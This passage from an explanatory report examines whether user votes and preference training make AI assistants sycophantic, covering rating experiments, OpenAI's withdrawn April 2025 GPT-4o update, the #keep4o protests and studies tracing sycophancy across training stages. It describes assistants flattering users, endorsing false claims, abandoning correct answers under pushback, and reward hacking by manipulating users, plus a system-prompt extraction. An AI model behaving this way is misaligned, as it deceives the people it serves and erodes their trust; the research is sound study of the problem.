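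These differences in ratings are modest. Judging by its confidence interval, the 0.46-point gap in the live chat is about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the agreeing chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other one about 59% of the time. Even so, with a penalty of 0.1, training on a 59% preference would turn a model that starts out agreeing half the time into one that agrees 97% of the time.

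Agreement mattered more than friendliness. In the first experiment, half of the participants read a version rewritten in the tone of a close friend, but the tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on intention to return. This suggests that a developer could reduce exclamation marks and pet names without removing what people reward in advice about a dispute. It doesn't rule out that a warm tone attracts more heart reactions or thumbs-up votes.

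The main weakness of these experiments is the alternative to agreement that they offered. In the live chat, the other chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The candid café answer is much milder than that. Someone might prefer agreement to harsh disapproval but prefer tactful honesty to both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

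In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that agreed with them. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their intention to return by 0.15 standard deviations, or by 0.11 if it also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. In the earlier live-chat experiment, agreement had raised that intention by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the warning may have removed a third to a half of the gain.

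The warning left people about as sure that they were right and about as unwilling to make amends, although the margins of error do not rule out a small benefit. Part of the appeal of a flattering answer seems to depend on people not recognising it as flattery, but much of it remains after a plain warning. The study had no candid chatbot, so it extends the earlier work but could not replicate the preference for agreement.

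### When more flattery earns nothing

Two other experiments used milder alternatives and didn't find that people preferred the more sycophantic chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students debug two machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that politely corrected them. The students performed significantly worse with the first chatbot, but they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Still, it suggests that people don't necessarily give lower ratings to a chatbot that corrects them tactfully, and that they won't vote against harmful agreement if they never find out it misled them.

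*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that extra sycophancy lowered ratings. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 types that included investing, giving money away and estimating a tax bill. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Participants rated the second chatbot less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05).

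Participants also chose whether to have the same chatbot in a later conversation, and the researchers acted on this choice for a random 1% of them. The choice could therefore have a real consequence, which is an advantage over asking people whether they intend to return. Fewer people wanted the more sycophantic chatbot again, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.10).

The ordinary chatbot in this experiment was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured what the person was inclined to do, and its sycophancy was typical of the 102 other models the researchers tested. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the amount of validation people like best. That would reconcile their result with Cheng and colleagues', since people could prefer agreement to condemnation but still find heavy flattery tiresome. Training on votes would then push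 a harsh assistant towards agreement but restrain one that already flatters too much.

The subject matter may also explain the difference. Someone who could lose money over a wrong tax estimate wants the right number, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want support. Having a best level of flattery for the average user also doesn't protect everyone, since a model that can recognise people who want more could still learn to give it to them.

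Different kinds of sycophancy may also affect trust in opposite ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In an experiment with high- and low-sycophancy chatbots, correlations between the scale's measures of sycophancy and trust ranged from −0.34 to +0.25, while correlations with intention to use the chatbot ranged from −0.23 to +0.32. People can therefore dislike one aspect of sycophancy and be attracted by another. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement raised trust when it came without flattery. If so, votes might train an assistant to stop flattering users but keep agreeing with them, which would make its sycophancy harder to notice.

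### How closely these experiments resemble real voting

Williams and colleagues' simulated users only partly reproduce self-selection in voting. The researchers found that language models were very bad at following instructions to vote only occasionally, so they had the simulated user rate everything and kept only the highest and lowest ratings. This captures the tendency of very good and very bad answers to attract votes, but not differences in how often people vote. The settings are also contrived, since the booking tool never works and people who go ahead with a harmful action always enjoy it at first. Williams and colleagues accept that only real use could show how common such behaviour is, but note that repeatedly releasing these models to collect ratings would be costly and might be unethical.

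The experiments with people use real raters, but the encounters are brief and artificial. According to the earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants in the live chat received $4 for about 20 minutes. The researchers turned away 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, because only those who recalled a conflict like one of four examples could take part. The conflicts were in the past and fairly minor. Someone who rates the chatbot highly right after the chat might think less of it a month later if the friendship hasn't recovered.

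Paying everyone to answer the same questions removes self-selection, which makes these studies a better guide than votes to what participants in general prefer. It also means they can't show whether people who like flattery are more likely to vote. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give a partial hint about heavy users. People who used AI at least weekly found the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than others did. If they also vote more, an assistant's approval rate will look too high. These frequent users were no more easily swayed towards what they already wanted to do, and if anything less so, but that doesn't show how much they like flattery.

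The live-chat experiment didn't measure whether people who choose to vote have different preferences from those who don't, but a small change would make that possible. The researchers could put optional thumbs buttons under each reply without mentioning them, ask everyone for a rating at the end, and compare the preferences of the two groups.

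## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users in a test had liked it, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update is the best-documented case of votes apparently making an assistant more sycophantic. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI or employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

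### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

Users immediately began posting examples. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A Wall Street Journal report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in February 2026, describes another who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. These users were baiting the model, so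 their examples show how flattering its answers could get but not how it usually answered.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed in training

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

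A new reward can therefore increase flattery in two ways, by diluting the existing reward or by favouring flattery itself. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its rewards, so the numbers here are invented. If the primary reward has all the weight and scores the candid café answer 0.3 higher than the flattering one, then with a penalty of 0.1, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often will learn to flatter 5% of the time. If the developer then moves 40% of the weight to a thumbs reward that scores both answers the same, the candid answer's advantage shrinks to 0.18 and flattery rises to 14%, even though the votes don't favour it. If the thumbs reward instead scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher, flattery rises to 55%. An increase in sycophancy after a developer adds votes therefore isn't enough to show that voters like sycophancy.

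OpenAI's statements also leave it unclear how new the use of votes was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described thumbs feedback as something the company already used to teach its models. Three days later, OpenAI called the thumbs data an "additional reward signal". Both descriptions can be true if votes had previously entered training in some other way, but OpenAI didn't explain.

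GPT-4o had also learned from another kind of vote, according to unnamed people involved in training who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposted the newspaper's December 2025 report by Sam Schechner and colleagues. The sources said that millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to compare two responses, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

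The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. The earlier version supposedly told the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe". OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night to try to remove much of the harm quickly, so it evidently expected instructions to make a difference. But a new instruction can suppress a habit that came from training, so this doesn't show where the flattery came from. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

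Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't attribute this finding to anyone by name. OpenAI was less definite, writing only that each change "may have played a part". Training the same update again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models would test whether that reward was the cause, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

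### How the update passed review

Engineers had made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI first picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Its offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

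OpenAI then A/B tested the remaining candidates with a small number of users. One version, which employees came to call HH, stood out. Four unnamed employees told the New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has confirmed that the test users seemed to like the model and that its A/B tests track usage patterns, but it has given no figures, and the claim about daily returns comes only from the four employees.

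Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used a research demonstration.

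The last check was a "vibe check", OpenAI's informal name for having experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also unnamed, said the team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. The company wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The difference affects how much blame the decision to release the update deserves. If the employees are right, staff had named the problem before the release, whereas in OpenAI's account the people deciding knew only of a vague unease.

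OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, citing positive signals from test users. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

A company can't cancel every release that a few experts dislike, since their taste may differ from that of most users. But OpenAI's experts had only a feeling to go on, and the company lacked a measurement that could have supported them. A sycophancy test would have produced a number to compare with the A/B results.

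### Whether frequent voters were responsible

The case shows that votes and A/B metrics can favour a model that its developer decides a few days later is worse. It doesn't show that participation bias caused this, because OpenAI published no breakdown of the votes by how often users voted.

Frequent voters may have liked flattery more than other users did, but there are other explanations. Most people may enjoy a compliment when they read it. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeing chatbot got higher ratings even when every participant rated it. People may also vote mostly at warm moments, as Meta's teams observed in their own products. Or the new reward may have weakened the old one's influence.

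If the four employees are right about daily returns, unequal voting can't be the full explanation. Users can return without voting, so the measure includes test users who never vote. It still under-represents people who seldom open ChatGPT, especially in a short test, and OpenAI hasn't said how long this one ran.

OpenAI could check this by comparing HH's lead over the previous version among people who vote often and people who rarely do. If the lead were similar in both groups, that would mean frequent voters hadn't skewed the test. If it appeared only among frequent voters, that would be the first direct evidence of participation bias in an assistant. To check the training data, OpenAI would also need to compare reward models trained with and without equal weight for each user.

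Legal proceedings may reveal some of the missing evidence. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

It is also unclear why test users liked a model that drew so many complaints after its release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. These users chose to speak up, just as users who vote on responses do, so their complaints don't prove that most people disliked HH. A silent majority could have liked it. OpenAI had a better reason than the complaints to withdraw it, because its behaviour violated a standard the company had already written down.

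OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That may explain why users would tire of praise after a week, but not why they complained right away. Another possible explanation is that users can compare screenshots after a public release, unlike in a private test. Someone who learns that ChatGPT is calling everyone a genius has less reason to enjoy hearing it. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banner made people somewhat less keen to return to a flattering chatbot, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it on the April update.

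### Former staff on training with thumbs-up votes

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the company's account by saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, wanted no reward signal to come from users. He argued that the damage from reward hacking depends on the source of the reward. A model that finds a shortcut in a mathematics test produces technically correct answers of little use, but when the reward comes from users, the shortcut is to manipulate them.

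Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, focused on the lack of a sycophancy test. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

Votes may be worth keeping because they contain information a developer can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI considers them often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lowe's worry seems most justified for thumbs-up, which people may give for a correct answer or for a pleasant one.

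Banning training on votes would not have been enough in this case, because users' preferences in the A/B test also led to HH's release.

OpenAI still uses user signals. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training so that they would not have too much influence. In December 2025, according to the report that Low reposted, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of LM Arena. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said the earlier use of these signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

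### The retirement of GPT-4o

ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback removed HH. The rollback restored a version from late March, which employees called GG, and Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The thumbs reward in the April update also can't explain the odd emails that Altman began to receive in March, before HH existed, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

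On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. More than half of the accounts posted just once, contributing 14% of the posts in total. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for things like work.

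On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. According to the same report in To Vima, a California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts and breakdowns among ChatGPT users, and at least one killing by a user.

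Many of GPT-4o's remaining users saw its effects very differently. One man told the newspaper that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), organisers accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long it would keep the model and how much notice it would give users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's retirement, and the 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each. Wu used a language model to classify the reasons people gave, assigning up to two per post. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 29% users' rights. The protesters were therefore asking for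 more than flattery, and many objected to how OpenAI had made the decision.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use the model. If one ChatGPT user in 20 had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Those users had to select it from a submenu for each new chat, and ChatGPT could still switch a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through.

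Still, the group was small, though it attracted a great deal of attention. Its questions dominated a livestreamed discussion with Altman in October 2025. A group of that size would have much less influence on a count of votes. If 0.1% of users each voted 50 times as often as everyone else, they would supply less than 5% of the total. To supply half, they would need to vote about 1,000 times as often. The protests are therefore not evidence that the same people had tipped the votes in April. The loudest users also don't always want warmth, since those who spoke up in April 2025 were complaining about flattery.

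Users who wanted GPT-4o back influenced later models through protest rather than votes. OpenAI wrote that feedback from "a subset" of its paying users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-4o for everyone.

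## How much of the behaviour can be traced to votes

The source of sycophancy is also unclear in cases other than the April update to GPT-4o. Shapira and colleagues note that studies linking sycophancy to preference training are mostly observational, and rarely separate the preferences in the data from what the reward model or the training algorithm does with them. To find the source, some researchers have checked whether people chose the more agreeable responses, and others have tested models after each stage of training to see when they became sycophantic.

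### Whether people choose the more agreeable response

Working at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The first consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. For the second, HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful of two responses, as if they had written the request themselves. For the third, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. A language model graded how each response treated the user's claims, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

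| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak, but the gaps look smaller than they are because many pairs of responses tied on agreeableness. When the responses differed, people in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% matches the preference estimated from Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Training could likewise amplify this preference into near-constant agreement, provided the reward model rewards agreement itself rather than something that tends to accompany it.

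Agreement is also often correct, so the grader judged whether each claim deserved it. The gaps for some types of claim were:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena voters favoured agreement most in the cases where it was least deserved, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred some resistance. The 23.4 figure is less certain than the overall gaps because the breakdown includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a gap based on 100 would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Two other language models also graded the data, and any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three found a positive overall gap in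 every dataset, with the smallest in Community Alignment, but they disagreed on whether HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena had the largest.

Across all types of claim, wrongful agreement had only a small advantage. In 10.9% of Arena comparisons, only the chosen response wrongly agreed with the user, and in 8.8% only the rejected one did. Voters disliked needless contradiction much more clearly. In 2.2% of comparisons, only the chosen response wrongly challenged a sound claim, and in 6.3% only the rejected one did. Part of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable. But a reward model trained on many sound claims could still learn to score agreement highly, even when the user is wrong.

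### Who is asked, and how

Of the three groups, Arena voters most closely resemble the people who vote in a product. They are unpaid volunteers who write their own prompts. Their preference for agreement grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when wrongly agreeing would do little harm to 16.3 when it could do serious harm. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. This may be because people want reassurance about their own problems but judge an imagined user's more coolly.

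Arena voters' preference for agreeable responses varied with whether their claim was valid and how open they seemed to criticism. When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5, so they slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The gap was +21.8 in favour of the more agreeable response when users made a valid claim and seemed closed to criticism.

Community Alignment may be different because its annotators were taking part in a study of values, which could have made them more careful about endorsing a moral error. Language doesn't explain the difference, because the gap was only 0.7 points among English conversations. Nationality alone doesn't explain it either, since the American annotators favoured agreement on some kinds of claim and resistance on others.

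The responses being compared may also matter. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, point out that Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so the answers differ mainly in content. Arena's pairs usually come from different models, so a voter who picks the more agreeable answer may actually be picking the better model. Since the raters, the task and the responses all differ between the datasets, comparing them can't isolate the effect of self-selection.

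Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets without deciding in advance which preferences to look for. They trained a small neural network to summarise the differences between the two responses in each pair using 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, and a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

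Preferences often conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked a critical stance that emphasised harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked it. Optimistic answers that left out criticism were 12 percentage points more likely to win with those annotators. People who seldom reward agreement with a false claim may therefore still prefer an answer that omits bad news.

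The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. When Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found that voters had overwhelmingly chosen unsafe content over a correct refusal. Some visitors probably come to the site to see what they can get a model to say, which a paid annotator has no reason to do.

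Movva and colleagues then tested whether a reward model learns this preference. They trained one on the Arena votes, and it identified the safe response in 8.9% of test questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised this to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other abilities. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model learns raters' tastes and that a limited number of votes can have a large effect. But it concerned refusals, and the same experiment on votes for flattery would be more informative about sycophancy.

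Votes on refusals can also affect which models look best. Reversing those votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Sycophancy from AI judges and user profiles

A reward model could also exaggerate the preferences it learns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found this for surface features on average, but results varied widely across the five features. Reward models' choices differed from the majority choice of three human judges in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but in only about 15% for list formatting.

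The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. The study therefore gives little reason to think that reward models favour flattery in particular more than people do. However, the flattery it tested was crude. For example, one rewritten answer congratulated the user on an insightful question about the benefits of exercise. Subtler agreement might give a different result.

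Language models acting as judges did much worse. Three of them, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. Newer models may judge differently, but a developer who replaced user votes with these judges could have ended up with a more flattering assistant.

An AI judge's instructions can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

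For each value, one copy of a small Llama model was trained with a judge that prioritised it and another with a judge that prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was 0.34 points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so prioritising the values added about two points. Among twenty randomly chosen values, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often rubrics do.

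An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with something doubtful. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of wrongful agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and nearly 18 for GPT-4o. A profile of someone else made little difference.

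The users were synthetic and the messages related closely to their profiles, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But it still makes it harder to blame votes for sycophancy in a particular release. If a developer changes both memory and the use of votes in one update, as OpenAI did in April 2025, either change could make the assistant more sycophantic.

These figures can't be used to rank the sources by importance, because the 8.6-point gap in Chatbot Arena describes which responses people chose, while the 2.95 and 6.97 points are changes in what models did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the preference data they examined, so they have no figure for how much votes changed a model's behaviour.

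### When open models become sycophantic

The strongest evidence against blaming preferences comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which followed three models whose developers had released a copy from each main stage of training. The first test measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when challenged. The second measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% is neutral. The third examined its advice on personal matters, including whether it validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

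| Test | Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
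| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

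On the advice test, the big increase came with supervised fine-tuning. For example, OLMo 3 validated the user's feelings in 26% of its answers to open-ended questions before this stage and 84% after it. Human advisers did so in 19%. At that point the model had learned from example answers, which developers select, and nobody had yet chosen between two of its responses.

Yang and colleagues also tried to find which training data caused the sycophancy. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly the training examples produced it. Fine-tuning examples produced the pattern about as strongly as preference examples in two of the three models, and there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four datasets that produced it most strongly in each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

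This part of the study is less convincing than the tests. The top dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 was a collection of maths problems about invented characters, such as a farmer weighing his cows. These problems contain no obvious flattery, so the pattern may partly reflect cheerful wording or named people. But in all three models, the chosen responses in the preference data produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, which suggests that preference training does push models towards it.

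### What the 92% figure means

Tülu 3's opinion score after fine-tuning was 92% of its score after preference training. That ratio is a poor measure of how much each stage contributed, because both scores include the 72.1% the model started with. Preference training accounted for 7.2 points of the 19.9-point rise, or more than a third.

High starting scores also leave little room for an increase. The reward gap that raised the café assistant's flattery from 50% to 91% would raise a model that starts at 92% only to 99%. A small change in SmolLM3's opinion score would therefore not have ruled out strong pressure towards agreement, but the score didn't change at all.

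Some large changes also don't show up in the averages. One part of the advice test uses forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. After preference training, OLMo 3 validated these posters' feelings more often (87.6% of cases, up from 74.0%) but accepted their version of events less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%). The other two models validated these posters less often after the training.

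In another test of the same OLMo 3 model, a much larger share of the sycophancy appeared during preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 different phrases, such as a demand that it admit its mistake. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. By this measure, 38% of the final sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 95% on Yang and colleagues' pushback test. That test included challenges backed by invented experts and citations, which may explain why the model gave in so often even before preference training.

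However, Blank and colleagues' result doesn't show that human raters caused the behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, describes two main kinds of preference data. In one, the language model GPT-4.1 judged responses from a range of models. In the other, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. The developers combined them because each improved different abilities.

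Most of the increase in sycophancy came from the Qwen pairs. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo 3 learned this tendency from the pairs. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The responses themselves looked harmless. Only 11 of the about 260,000 pairs in the preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant abandoning a right answer. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase, so most of the increase depended on the contrast with the rejected ones.

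Preference training can spread sycophancy even if no rater likes it. Suppose users vote for a stronger model's answers because they are more accurate, and that model also gives in more easily when challenged. Training on those votes could pass on both traits. This could happen with Chatbot Arena data, because it compares different models, although Blank and colleagues' main experiments used AI-generated pairs instead of users' votes. Giving every user equal weight wouldn't help in this case, because a preference for sycophancy wouldn't be the cause.

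Preference training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on which models write the responses. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced sycophancy on Blank and colleagues' test. When they kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen models, the sycophancy rate rose to more than double its level before preference training.

### What the open models say about live products

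Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences. Their results are strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic without learning from its users. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of users' votes, because none of these models learned from votes cast in a live product. The preferences tested were largely those of other language models. OLMo 3's preference data came from the Qwen pairs and an AI judge, Tülu 3's came from an AI judge, and SmolLM3 used versions of Tülu 3's data.

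Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier in training. Larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training themselves, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. As a first check, they used their activity pattern to score a dataset of human preferences from Reddit, which scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data. But Reddit users like criticism more than some other groups do, so they are a poor stand-in for people who vote on an assistant's answers.

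The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more to pushback, so the balance between stages could differ in a commercial assistant.

A company deciding whether to train on votes also has a narrower question than Yang and colleagues do. Its assistant is usually somewhat sycophantic already, so it needs to know how much votes would add. If wrongful agreement rises from 60% to 65% after the company adds votes and changes nothing else, the votes caused the whole increase, even though 92% of the sycophancy was there before. Meta's heart experiment comes closest to measuring such a change, but Han and colleagues tracked hearts, tone, helpfulness and safety, not how often each version endorsed a user's mistake.

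## Statistical corrections to self-selected votes

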